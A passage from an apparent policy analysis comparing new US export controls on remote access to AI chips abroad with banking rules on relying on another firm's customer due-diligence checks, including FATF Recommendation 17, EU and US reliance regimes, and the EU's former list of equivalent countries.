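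Neither control covers chips installed in the United States, because those chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 758 H100s in Texas without triggering the November 2026 rule, although the 2024 proposal would have required the US provider to identify the company.

Another exception covers computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it has done. However, Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it, because the Bureau says in its introduction to the rule that data centres serving such systems can continue for only 90 days without a licence.

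### Who owns the customer, and whom the customer serves

The licence requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. But the customer check must also cover whether anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer, according to a regulatory note quoted in the National Law Review. The Bureau says this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

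The quoted wording sets no minimum shareholding, so a Norwegian file based on a 25 percent threshold could again omit a relevant investor. If a Chinese fund owned 20 percent of the Singaporean developer and had no say in its management, the stake would probably not make a licence necessary, since the developer's headquarters and parent are outside China. But the provider would still need to do more research to answer the ownership question properly.

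Holland & Knight thinks the note may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. This would matter if, for example, a Chinese company held few shares but could appoint most of the board.

Even a complete ownership file may not be enough, because the rule also covers computing provided *for* a restricted company, including when the data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains or helps train a model for a Chinese company, or provides one to it. The Singaporean developer could have only Singaporean owners and still bring its Norwegian provider under the rule by selling its model to a manufacturer in China.

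A data centre can learn who its customer's clients are only by asking the customer, and the answer may change after the contract begins. A second provider therefore could not reuse an earlier check of those clients, or of a rental's purpose. Clients are also harder to verify than directors or shareholders, because no public register lists them.

### What the chip supplier has to obtain

Under the rule, a chip supplier that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must obtain information about the foreign data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to the Bureau. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal.

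If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the Bureau treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the problem before it ships. The presumption applies whether the data centre is hiding something or a privacy law prevents it from disclosing the file. A Norwegian provider that follows Norwegian law might therefore find that its supplier will not sell to it.

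The rule specifies the ownership information the check must include but does not appear to prescribe the documents needed to prove it. This leaves room for different national checks. It also makes suppliers unsure what the Bureau will consider sufficient, and a cautious supplier is likely to ask for more than the minimum.

The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing more than the threshold to restricted companies, the Bureau treats the change as a transfer of the chips, which requires a licence. This can apply to a new owner that had no part in the original purchase. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient in writing about this requirement and tell it to follow the Bureau's guidance on customer checks.

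Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the rule leaves important questions open about which arrangements qualify for this period. It adds that existing contracts may not give data centres or suppliers the right to the information they now need.

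### How the rule treats other countries

Under the rule, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the Bureau sees a high risk that the chips will end up with unauthorised users. According to Katten, when reviewing licence applications, the Bureau considers each country's export controls and its cooperation with the Bureau. Better enforcement in Malaysia could therefore help a Malaysian data centre obtain chips.

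This still falls short of recognition, because the Bureau would weigh Malaysia's system alongside other evidence in a decision about one shipment, and could decide differently on the next. Export controls also differ from customer checks. Malaysian customs officers might track imported chips very well while nobody inspects how data centres identify the people who rent those chips.

The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for the country in the export control system, and may put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. Good supervision, however, does not earn a country an automatic exemption from the customer-check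 duties.

The rules treat companies headquartered in the United States more favourably. A US-owned data centre in Malaysia does not need the new country licence, although its supplier must send the Bureau monthly reports. A Malaysian-owned data centre needs the licence even if it checks its customers at least as thoroughly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that other export controls still apply, so the US-owned data centre would still have to monitor how much computing power it provided to restricted companies.

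The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a different arrangement. In July 2026 the Bureau approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips and servers there without a licence. Holland & Knight report that the November rule requires a licence for other deliveries to the UAE. This resembles the old approved-operator idea, but it came from an intergovernmental agreement, the AI cooperation framework of May 2025.

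The Bureau's announcement gives the military partnership between the two countries as the main reason for the approval, and also mentions the UAE's commitments to prevent misuse of US technology and to invest in US data centres. It does not say what customer checks the approved companies must carry out, who inspects them, or whether the United States accepts the UAE's findings. Without those terms, the arrangement is hard to treat as a precedent for recognising customer checks. Approval to receive chips would probably not exempt a UAE data centre from the worldwide control on serving restricted companies, which the National Law Review says has no licence exceptions.

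Customer checks apply even to direct sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau began reviewing case by case applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips there. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires the recipient to check its customers rigorously enough to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also show that the sale would not reduce supply for US customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

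The United States is therefore willing to consider a check done by a Chinese company, but it makes that check a condition of a US licence. Recording real identities, as China's fraud law requires, would presumably not be enough for a Chinese cloud company to meet that condition.

### Whether a foreign government's supervision could satisfy the rule

Under the control on data centres, foreign supervision seems to serve only as evidence. The rule requires the supplier to get information about the data centre's own checks, and does not appear to let the supplier rely on a certificate from the data centre's government instead.

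Suppose a Norwegian supervisor had inspected the provider and found its customer files accurate. The supplier could cite this finding to argue that it had no reason to distrust the provider's answers, and the finding might help resolve a warning sign. However, the supplier would still need to know whether the files covered ownership and control from restricted countries. A certificate of compliance with Norwegian law would show this only if Norwegian law required providers to check for such ownership and control.

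The Japanese provider would face a similar limit if it wanted to reuse the Norwegian check on the Singaporean developer. Its chip supplier would ask about the Japanese provider's own checks. The rule does not seem to forbid the provider from basing its file on the Norwegian check, but neither the supplier nor the Bureau would have to accept the result.

Both providers would have to ask the developer much the same question about its ownership, because both buy US chips. The rule therefore partly harmonises the checks without any agreement between Norway, Japan and the United States. The developer would still have to be checked twice, and its details might then pass to two suppliers and possibly to the US government.

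### Reactions from companies and governments

Much of the early published response has come from law firms that advise the companies involved. Holland & Knight expect a significant compliance burden for chip designers, exporters, data centres and cloud companies. Katten recommend that data centres' contracts ban unauthorised resale and use by restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. They also advise lenders to look at a data centre's customers before financing it, since a licensing problem could interrupt its income.

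Katten are less concerned about data centres in Europe and other places outside the listed countries, which can continue to buy US hardware for ordinary customers. The difficulty for these companies will be large customers with Chinese connections and resellers that will not disclose their own customers.

The five countries' governments appear to have said little publicly about the rule so far. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but it isn't clear that this was a response to the rule. The disclosures could show how many chips a data centre had, and perhaps strengthen Malaysia's case in licence reviews, but they would not identify who rented them.

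### The dispute over legal authority

The Bureau regulates exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip abroad sends the customer none of these, since the chip stays in the data centre and the customer only gets the use of it. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Bureau had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. The firm says the new rule appears to expand the Bureau's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

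The Bureau calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. Its best argument is probably that the rule still regulates chips. A supplier needs permission to send them to a particular kind of data centre, and a data centre needs permission to use them differently. Export law has long restricted what people may do with US goods after they leave the country. The argument seems stronger for new shipments than for chips already abroad, where a new rental contract may be the only change.

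In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau clearer authority, by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). WilmerHale says the Bureau had supported the bill, apparently assuming that it needed a change in the law. That weakens the claim that the Bureau already had the power but doesn't disprove it, because a legislature may also pass a law to confirm an existing power and avoid litigation.

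The Bureau's reading of the 2023 control is more contentious because it applies to past conduct. A data centre that rented most of its chips to a Chinese company in 2024 may have relied on the earlier advice about computing services. The Bureau now says that supplying chips for such an arrangement already required a licence. It encourages companies to report possible violations themselves, though Katten suggests that they speak to a lawyer first.

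A successful legal challenge could remove much of the reason for suppliers to collect foreign customer checks. The Bureau could also change the rule after the comment period ends in January 2027. Foreign data centres therefore have to set up their checks now, and perhaps renegotiate contracts to do so, without knowing how long the US requirement will stay as it is.

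## Banks that rely on another bank's customer checks abroad

The US chip rule leaves open whether a data centre may base its customer file on a foreign company's check. Many countries let banks do something similar, on conditions set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that Egan and Heim wanted governments to copy for computing power. FATF also assesses how well governments apply its standards.

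Recommendation 17 of the FATF Recommendations (2012) covers reliance on third parties. It is optional, so a country can forbid reliance. FATF adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026. Its table of amendments, which stops at February 2025, lists no change to Recommendation 17.

For example, a Canadian shipping company has an account with a bank in Toronto and wants to open one in Paris. The Toronto bank has already identified the company and traced its owners, and the Paris bank would like to rely on those checks.

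### What Recommendation 17 requires

FATF divides customer due diligence into four tasks: identifying the customer, identifying its beneficial owners, establishing the purpose of the account and monitoring the relationship.

Under Recommendation 17, the Paris bank can rely on the Toronto bank for everything except monitoring. The Toronto bank can't monitor an account in Paris because it doesn't see the payments. Under EU law, monitoring also includes periodic reviews of the customer file, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026). The Paris bank would therefore have to update the ownership details it got from the Toronto bank.

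A bank can rely on a third party to tell it the purpose of an account, which makes sense when the third party introduces the customer. If the Toronto bank refers the shipping company to the bank in Paris, it can ask what the Paris account is for and pass on the answer. Otherwise, its file only shows why the company wanted an account in Toronto.

The Paris bank must obtain the necessary information immediately. It needs the owners' names to compare them with sanctions lists, so a message that the company has passed a check would not be enough.

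The supporting documents can stay in Toronto, but the Paris bank must take adequate steps to satisfy itself that the Toronto bank will send copies on request and without delay. This spares both banks some paperwork. However, if the Toronto bank closes, or a secrecy law stops it from sending the file, the Paris bank will have the customers' names but no evidence to support them.

The Paris bank must also satisfy itself that the Toronto bank has measures in place to meet FATF's standards on due diligence and record-keeping, and that an authority regulates, supervises or monitors it for this work. Those standards require banks to keep customer records for at least five years after the relationship ends. The third party doesn't have to be a bank. A law firm could qualify in a country that supervises lawyers' compliance with money-laundering rules, but a company that sells identity checks without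 such supervision could not.

Governments decide which countries the third party may be based in, and should consider what they know about the risk in each. In the example, the relevant country is Canada, because the Toronto bank did the check there. The Paris bank separately assesses the risk of the shipping company's own business, including the countries its ships visit.

Even if all these conditions are met, the Paris bank remains responsible for the customer check. If the Toronto bank missed an owner, the French supervisor can take action against the Paris bank. The Toronto bank may also have broken Canadian law, but that doesn't excuse the Paris bank.

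### Outsourcing, groups and correspondent banks

FATF excludes outsourcing from Recommendation 17. When the Paris bank relies on the Toronto bank, the Toronto bank has its own relationship with the shipping company and checks it under the Toronto bank's procedures. When the Paris bank outsources, it hires a company to carry out checks under the Paris bank's procedures and control. The EU's new anti-money-laundering law, Regulation 2024/1624, treats the hired company as part of the bank. The bank must notify its supervisor before the work starts and regularly check that the company follows the bank's procedures. It can't outsource the customer's risk rating or the decision to accept the customer.

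The conditions are easier to meet when both banks belong to the same group. FATF allows the authorities to treat a group's policies as satisfying the conditions on documents and supervision, if the whole group applies adequate standards and an authority supervises them at group level. Under the EU Regulation, an internal procedure can replace the written agreement that unrelated firms need. A parent company must also make its foreign branches and subsidiaries follow EU standards, or equivalent ones, where local requirements are weaker, so the group has common rules even if the two countries do not. If local law prevents this and the group's other safeguards are insufficient, the supervisor can order the parent to close its operations in that country.

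In *correspondent banking*, one bank provides services to another, and payments by the second bank's customers pass through the first. The Toronto bank might hold a euro account in Paris and use it to pay the shipping company's European suppliers. The shipping company would remain a customer of the Toronto bank alone. The Paris bank would assess the Toronto bank's business, reputation, supervision and controls instead of checking the shipping company.

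If the shipping company can use the Toronto bank's account in Paris directly, the EU also requires the Paris bank to be satisfied that the Toronto bank has verified the company's identity, continues to monitor it and can supply its details on request. A cloud company that sells capacity to a reseller is in much the same position as the Paris bank, because the reseller's customers run their work on the cloud company's chips. Correspondent banking may therefore be a better model for resellers than Recommendation 17.

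The EU's new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) can also warn banks about an individual foreign bank and recommend action when financial supervisors in the EU agree that the bank's failings may put its EU partners at risk. AMLA must first consult the foreign bank's supervisor, which has two months to reply. Once AMLA issues a recommendation, EU banks must end the relationship unless they conclude that safeguards can adequately reduce the risk. No authority appears to do this for cloud companies.

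### Why the EU accepts some foreign checks

Regulation 2024/1624 applies from 10 July 2027. Its preamble says banks may rely on another bank's customer checks to avoid identifying the same customer repeatedly. According to the preamble, groups can also expect to save money by sharing their systems.

The Paris bank could use the Toronto bank's check if Canada's due diligence and record-keeping rules were equivalent to the EU's and its supervision were consistent with EU standards. The two banks would need a written agreement on how the Toronto bank sends information and documents, and the Toronto bank would have to send them within five working days. The Paris bank could not rely on a bank in a country that the EU has identified under the Regulation as a money-laundering risk, unless that bank is a branch or subsidiary of an EU bank and meets the conditions for groups.

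Equivalence is hard to establish, even on the basic question of who owns a company. The Regulation generally counts anyone with a stake of 25 percent or more as a beneficial owner. But according to its preamble, EU member states have used inconsistent methods to calculate indirect ownership, so they could identify different beneficial owners for the same company.

Suppose one person owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 30 percent of the shipping company. Multiplying the two figures gives 18 percent, which is below the threshold. However, the person controls the holding company and can decide how it votes its 30 percent. A bank that only multiplied the figures would leave this person out of the file. The Regulation requires banks to check for control as well. The Commission can also lower the threshold for riskier types of company, normally to 15 percent or less, which could leave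 gaps in the Toronto bank's file.

Under the Regulation, the Paris bank decides whether it can rely on the Toronto bank. It must consider geographical risk and any relevant guidance from the Commission, AMLA or other authorities. AMLA has until 10 July 2027 to issue guidelines on reliance, including how supervisors should treat it. The Regulation starts to apply that same day, so banks may not have the guidelines before then.

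### Why the US rule stops at US-supervised firms

The US rule on identifying bank customers also lets a bank rely on another firm's checks, but the Toronto bank could not qualify. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires the other firm to come under a US rule on anti-money-laundering programmes and to have a "Federal functional regulator", one of the federal agencies that supervise banks and other financial firms. A New York branch of the Toronto bank might qualify, since US authorities supervise such branches.

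The reliance must also be reasonable. The other firm must agree by contract to certify every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering programme and will carry out the specified parts of the relying bank's identification programme. The provision resembles outsourcing in that the other firm agrees to meet the relying bank's requirements.

The US rule gives the relying bank a protection that FATF and the EU do not offer. When the US Treasury and the bank regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they explained that a bank would not be held responsible for the other firm's failure if it could show that its reliance was reasonable and that it had the required contract and certifications. If either firm failed to meet the conditions, the bank would remain solely responsible.

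The regulators' explanation of the provision does not discuss foreign firms, but the provision's design suggests why they are left out. If a New York bank relied on a Boston bank and the Boston bank made a mistake, a US regulator could still pursue the Boston bank. The regulators also said they expected to share information about whether firms were meeting the conditions. If the New York bank could shift responsibility to a bank in Toronto, US regulators might be unable to pursue either bank.

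The regulators seem willing to release a bank from responsibility for customer checks only when another firm under federal supervision takes them over. For example, a bank may use a car dealer as its agent to verify a car buyer's identity for a loan, but the bank remains responsible for the dealer's work.

| | EU Regulation, from July 2027 | US identification rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can the other firm be abroad? | Yes, with equivalent rules and suitable supervision | Only if it meets the US supervision conditions |
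| What can the bank take over? | Identity, beneficial owners and purpose | Any procedure in its identification programme |
| What must the other firm provide? | Information, and copies of documents on request | A contract and yearly certification |
| Who is responsible for a bad check? | The relying bank | Not the relying bank, if it met the conditions |

The EU accepts some foreign checks but leaves responsibility with the relying bank. The United States releases the bank from responsibility but accepts checks only from firms it supervises. Mutual recognition of the kind described earlier for Norway and Japan would go further than either, because the host state would both accept a foreign check and free its own company from responsibility for it.

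A New York bank could still use a reference from the Toronto bank to support its own identity check, because the US rule lets banks verify identity by checking references with other financial institutions, among other methods. The New York bank would remain responsible for the check.

### A file that is good enough at home but not abroad

Differences in record-keeping can prevent reliance even when both countries have thorough checks. US banks do not have to keep copies of the documents they used to verify a customer. For a passport, they can record the number, place of issue and dates instead. Regulators dropped the requirement to keep copies from the 2003 rule after banks complained about the burden.

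Suppose a Paris bank relied on a New York bank to check a customer. Under the EU Regulation, the Paris bank would have to ensure that the New York bank could send the documents or trustworthy sources used in the check. But the New York bank might have followed US law and still have only a description of them to send.

Banks may also no longer have records of how they verified customers with older accounts. US banks must keep a customer's basic details for five years after the account closes, but can discard the records of how they verified those details five years after making the records. The regulators thought the verification records would probably be out of date by then. If a company opened its New York account in 2020 and approached the Paris bank in 2027, the New York bank might know the customer well but no longer have evidence of the original check.

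The Paris bank would also need to know how thorough the check was. A US bank can generally accept a government-issued identity document without confirming that the government validly issued it, unless it shows obvious signs of fraud. This is sensible for a bank that can't query the passport office, but if the bank misses a good forgery, another bank relying on its check could accept the forgery too.

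### How banks use reliance in practice

No published figures appear to show how often banks accept another bank's check, or how often they repeat one they could have accepted. Enforcement cases centered on reliance on a foreign firm also seem rare. This may be because reliance works well, because banks seldom use it, or because supervisors punish banks for poor customer files without recording whether another firm supplied them.

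The available evidence comes mainly from banks, which have an interest in fewer checks. In comments on the 2003 US rule, some complained that a customer with a credit card, a mortgage and a brokerage account at three companies in one group might face much the same check three times. They also objected to the cost of keeping duplicate records. The regulators accepted that reliance would be useful in some circumstances and added the provision to the final rule.

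More than twenty years later, Luxembourg's bankers' association (ABBL) made a similar complaint about the EU's new rules. A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on group-wide requirements and guidelines for BWRAs* explains that AMLA sought comments on its draft standards for groups by 15 June 2026. In its response, ABBL (2026) asked AMLA to say expressly that companies in a group may rely on each other's anti-money-laundering work. It argued that duplicate processes would otherwise be unavoidable.

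This request is surprising because the Regulation already allows reliance within groups. Before they stop repeating checks, the banks probably want to know that supervisors will accept the practice, since legal permission is of little use to a compliance department that expects an inspector to question it.

ABBL also pointed out that a parent company may have no enforceable authority over a sister company that is a separate legal entity. If banks in the same group have these doubts under one set of EU rules, unrelated cloud companies in Norway and Japan would have more.

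### The Norwegian file under Recommendation 17

If Japan added a version of Recommendation 17 to its cloud rules, the Japanese provider could use the Norwegian provider's file on the Singaporean AI developer, provided the Norwegian provider and its supervision met the conditions. An advantage of reliance is that Japan could make this change without an agreement with Norway.

The Japanese provider could fairly easily rely on the Norwegian provider's checks of the developer's identity and owners. It could rely on the Norwegian provider for the purpose of the new rental only if that provider had asked about it, for instance because it had no free chips and was referring the developer to Japan. The Japanese provider would have to monitor the developer's computing itself, as a bank monitors its own accounts. It would also have to find out about later changes in ownership, because Recommendation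 17 does not require the Norwegian provider to report them.

Immediate access to the information is technically simple because an ownership file is small, but the Norwegian provider has no obvious reason to help a competitor win its customer. Neither Recommendation 17 nor the EU Regulation obliges a firm to let others rely on its customer checks. The Japanese provider could pay for the file, or the developer could insist on the arrangement when signing its Norwegian contract. A developer spending tens of millions of dollars probably has the bargaining power to do that.

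The Norwegian provider can supply copies on request only if it keeps the documents. If Norwegian law copied the 2024 US proposal, the provider could delete its records two years after the account closed. A Japanese inspector who asked about the developer in the third year might find that the evidence no longer existed. The Japanese provider could protect itself by collecting copies of everything at the start, but that would be most of the work of a new check. It would be simpler for Norway to require providers to keep the documents for as long as a foreign provider relied on them, plus a few years.

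The supervision condition is the largest obstacle. Authorities inspect banks' customer files, and a Paris bank can find out whether the Toronto bank is supervised in this way. Few states have begun to supervise customer checks by cloud companies. An authority that inspects a data centre's network security would meet the condition only if it also checked whether the customer files were accurate. A private audit could provide some reassurance, but auditors usually cannot punish the provider or order it to correct its files.

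The Japanese provider might do better to rely on the developer's bank in Singapore. The bank already has a supervisor, a duty to keep records and a reason to monitor ownership for as long as the account is open. It also knows the local company register better than a provider in Norway is likely to. Recommendation 17 is about financial firms that rely on others, so Japan's cloud law would have to expressly allow cloud providers to rely on banks. The bank would need the developer's consent and probably a fee. Its file would lack facts that matter only for computing, such as whether the developer trains models for a company in China. But the bank might meet the supervision condition years before any cloud provider could.

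Country risk is also difficult to assess, because Japan would have nothing comparable to FATF's evaluations of banking rules when judging Norway. The US lists of countries that need licences for chips would help little, because they reflect security policy and the risk of diversion, not the accuracy of customer files. Singapore is on one of those lists, but Recommendation 17's country condition would apply to Norway, where the check took place. The Japanese provider would consider the customer's links to Singapore in its own assessment.

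The Japanese provider would be responsible for errors, though it isn't clear what that would involve. If the Norwegian provider's customer file omitted a Chinese investor who owned 30 percent of the developer through two holding companies, the Japanese provider might face a fine. Its chip supplier might have to explain to the US Bureau of Industry and Security why it considered the Japanese provider's checks adequate. A contract claim against the Norwegian provider could fail if that provider had followed Norwegian law and promised nothing more.

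Banking law at least settles which firm the relying bank's supervisor can take action against. For cloud providers, the two governments would have to decide whether an honest mistake is an offence, and the providers would have to specify in their contract who pays for it. The US control on chips would still apply, whatever they agreed.

Some of these difficulties would shrink if one company owned both providers. A cloud company with subsidiaries in Norway and Japan could use one procedure, keep one file on the developer and decide internally who bears the cost of an error. The FATF conditions would still require a supervisor for the group. But reliance within groups looks like the easiest part of the banking model to apply to cloud providers, and it could cover many customers if a few large companies operate in both countries. Such reliance would also give those companies an advantage over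 small providers, which would have to find partners or repeat the checks.

### Whether reliance is worthwhile if responsibility stays put

A sceptic could argue that none of this would help the Japanese provider much. Because it remains responsible for errors, it may re-examine the file, and it would then pay for most of a new check on top of the agreement with the Norwegian provider.

The argument is stronger for some providers than for others, as an example with invented costs shows. Say that a full check of a company with several holding companies costs the Japanese provider $2,000, and reviewing a Norwegian file costs $300. Each time it relies on such a file, it saves $1,700. If it costs $50,000 to assess Norwegian rules and negotiate an agreement, the provider needs 30 shared customers to recover the money:

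$50,000 ÷ $1,700 = 29.4

A provider that rents large clusters to a handful of AI developers may never share 30 customers with one Norwegian company. A provider with thousands of small customers would save little on each check. Even if reviewing the Norwegian files cost nothing, it would need 1,283 shared customers to break even at the $39 per check that the US Department of Commerce assumed in 2024. Reliance therefore suits large international banks better than most cloud companies, because banks are more likely to share many customers with complicated ownership.

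Responsibility adds a further cost, though a smaller one than the sceptic suggests. The Japanese provider would also be responsible for mistakes in its own check, so what matters is whether the Norwegian provider makes more of them. Suppose the Japanese provider misses an important owner in 1 percent of cases and the Norwegian provider in 2 percent. If each missed owner led to a penalty of $250,000, reliance would add an expected cost of:

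(0.02 − 0.01) × $250,000 = $2,500

That is more than the $1,700 saved. If the Norwegian provider missed an owner in 1.5 percent of cases, the expected cost would be $1,250 and reliance would still save money. Not every missed owner would lead to a penalty, so the real cost would probably be lower. But the Japanese provider doesn't know the Norwegian provider's error rate, and with these figures a difference of 0.68 percentage points between their error rates is enough to cancel the saving.

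The Japanese provider may still have reasons to rely on the Norwegian provider's check. The Norwegian check might be more accurate than its own, in which case relying on it would reduce expected penalties as well as work. The Japanese provider could also ask for a contract that compensates it if the file proves wrong. Saving time may also be worth more than saving the fee for a check. If a developer needs 4,000 chips next week, a provider that can receive a complete file within five working days may win the contract over one that needs a month to trace the developer's owners.

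The Japanese government also has a reason to leave its provider responsible. A provider that is liable for a bad check has an incentive to choose careful partners and to stop relying on them when their files prove unreliable. The US approach weakens this incentive but keeps part of it by requiring that reliance be reasonable. The US can accept this because federal regulators supervise the other firm. Japan could not send inspectors to the Norwegian provider without Norway's permission, so releasing the Japanese provider from responsibility would be riskier.

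Much of the $50,000 in the example would pay for a judgement about Norwegian law and supervision that every other Japanese provider would also have to make. Providers might reach different conclusions, and none could inspect the Norwegian supervisor's work. The Japanese government could make that judgement once and publish it, so that providers would not each have to decide whether Norway's system was good enough. They would still be responsible for the files they used.

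## The European Union's list of countries with equivalent money-laundering rules

EU governments made a shared judgement of this kind for banks in April 2008, when they agreed a list of 13 countries and territories outside the EU whose money-laundering rules their banks could treat as equivalent to the EU's own. The law behind the list expired in June 2017. The EU now publishes a list of countries whose safeguards it considers weak, and Russia has been on both lists.

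### What a bank in an equivalent country gained

The list grew out of the European Union's Third Anti-Money Laundering Directive (*Directive 2005/60/EC*). The Directive gave two advantages to banks in countries with equivalent rules and supervision. If the Toronto bank from the earlier example opened its own account with the Paris bank, the Paris bank could apply *simplified due diligence*, skipping some or all of the usual checks. The Paris bank could also rely on the Toronto bank's checks of a shared customer, such as the shipping company, but it remained responsible for them.

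The Paris bank still had to gather enough information to establish that the Toronto bank qualified. If it suspected money laundering, it had to do the full check.

Between member states, the Directive came closer to mutual recognition. A country that let its banks rely on each other's customer checks also had to let them accept checks by banks elsewhere in the EU, even if those banks had used different documents. Member states got this treatment automatically, which could be generous. In Mondaq's *Getting Out of Europe*, the lawyer David McCluskey pointed out that Greece had still not put the Directive into law by August 2008, but Greek firms qualified under British rules because of where they were based.

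### How governments agreed on the list

The Directive did not define equivalence, but it required member states to inform each other and the European Commission when they thought a country qualified. The Commission said it had no power to create a binding list and could only act as an "honest broker", so the member states negotiated a list in a committee on money laundering.

| Version | Countries and territories | Change |
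|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 13: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Russia, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, United States | First list |
| 2011 | 13 | India and South Korea joined; Argentina and New Zealand left |
| June 2012 | 12 | Russia left |

According to the British government, the main criterion was how well a country had done in evaluations against the FATF Recommendations. But the list followed the evaluations only loosely. It included the United States, which FATF had rated non-compliant with four of its 40 Recommendations, but not the Cayman Islands, which complied fully or largely with 78 percent. McCluskey reports a widespread suspicion that such exclusions were political. The British government acknowledged that other Europeans' distrust of tax havens had made it harder to include British overseas territories.

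Argentina and New Zealand lost their places on the list because of poor evaluation results, according to *Circular 10/2011 (GW)* (2011) from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported that a Latvian finance official attributed New Zealand's removal more specifically to its role in laundering hundreds of millions through banks in Riga.

Russia's inclusion had looked doubtful from the start. When the UK Treasury published the list in May 2008, it warned firms to keep assessing risk for themselves. The legal publisher i-law suspected that the Treasury expected compliance officers to laugh at the Russian entry. FATF adopted its third evaluation of Russia only in June 2008, two months after EU governments had agreed the list, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of the Russian Federation* (2013).

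Russia stayed on the list in the 2011 revision, and the French Ministry of the Economy's *Arrêté du 27 juillet 2011* (2011) wrote its listing into French law that July. Russia no longer appears in the June 2012 version of the list. OCCRP attributes the removal to weak safeguards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and adds that the EU was alarmed by corruption there.

### One list, many different checks

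Each member state decided how to apply the list. Luxembourg's *Règlement grand-ducal du 29 juillet 2008* (2008) treated Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man as equivalent, an option the common list left open. Germany did not recognise them until 2011, so for three years a Jersey bank could qualify for lighter checks in Luxembourg but not on the same basis in Germany. McCluskey warned that companies might route their business through whichever member state recognised their home country as equivalent.

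The *Report on the legal and regulatory provisions and supervisory expectations* (2012), by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (EBA, ESMA and EIOPA), surveyed national practice. Fifteen member states had written a list of equivalent countries into legislation, and three had put one into rules issued by the supervisor. Six left the judgement to each firm. In seven states, firms could treat a country as equivalent only if it was on the national list.

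The exemption varied even more. When a customer qualified for simplified checks, 14 member states still required firms to identify it, but only five required them to verify its identity. Nineteen required continuing monitoring, while four waived every check. All but one let firms skip checks on the beneficial owners. The Toronto bank could therefore count as equivalent throughout the EU and still have to give different information in each country.

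The EU Member States' *Înțelegerea comună a Statelor Membre UE privind țările terțe echivalente* (2012), a Romanian version of the June 2012 list, describes a place on the list as only a presumption in favour of simplified checks. BaFin called the list an indicator and told firms to judge each case by its circumstances. A bank that had accepted a suspicious Russian customer with few checks in 2010 would have had a poor defence if it had relied only on the list.

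### Why the EU gave up the list

EBA, ESMA and EIOPA found problems with both ways of judging foreign countries. Firms that made their own judgments might lack the knowledge or business incentive to be objective. Governments that set a list in law might be slow to change it, and the list could discourage firms from looking closely at individual customers.

FATF had also criticised EU countries over the exemption. It understood simplified due diligence to mean doing every check in less detail, but some member states waived the checks altogether. It objected to the presumption that every EU member complied with the rules, and to some states extending the exemption to countries on the equivalence list.

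FATF's 2012 revision of its Recommendations put more weight on risk. According to the European Commission's review of the Third Directive, countries had to identify where their risks were higher and could allow simpler checks where they were lower. An exemption that depended mainly on which country a bank was in did not fit this approach well, which is probably the main reason the European Union's *Fourth Money Laundering Directive* (2015) had no list of equivalent countries. Banks could still apply simplified checks, but they had to determine that the particular relationship was low-risk.

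The change doesn't prove the old list let much dirty money through. According to the summary in Parltrack's *Money laundering*, the Commission's review found no fundamental shortcomings in the Third Directive. Nobody appears to have published a count of cases in which a bank from a listed country abused the exemption. The rules on reliance between banks also kept the idea of equivalence.

### Listing the countries with weak safeguards

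The Fourth Directive instead required the Commission to identify countries with "strategic deficiencies" in their defences against money laundering. Firms must apply *enhanced due diligence*, a stricter check, to business involving those countries.

The EU's first list of high-risk countries, in July 2016, followed FATF's lists, according to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*. From 2018 the Commission added its own assessments. Its 2019 draft named 23 countries and territories. The additions included Saudi Arabia, Puerto Rico and Guam, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of new list of 23 third countries at high risk*. Member state governments unanimously rejected the draft in March 2019. They complained that the process was not transparent and did not respect the countries' right to be heard, according to europa.ba (2019), an EU website.

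The Commission then agreed to consult a country on its preliminary findings and seek its commitment to specific reforms before considering whether to list it, according to i-aml's *Revised methodology for the identification of high-risk third countries*. Removing a country can be just as contentious. In April 2024 the European Parliament opposed removing the United Arab Emirates, which held up all updates to the list until June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission updates list of high-risk EU countries*.

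The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/46* (2026), adopted in December 2025, added Russia to the high-risk list. FATF had not put Russia on either of its lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine and others, according to MoneyLaundering.com's *EU Adds Russia to AML Watchlist* (2025). EU firms must now apply enhanced checks to any relevant business with a Russian connection, according to *European Union Deems Russia a "High-Risk Third Country" for AML Purposes* by Burrell, Osborn-King and colleagues (2026). Fifteen years earlier, some of the same firms could have applied simplified checks to Russian banks.

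### Who pays when a list is wrong

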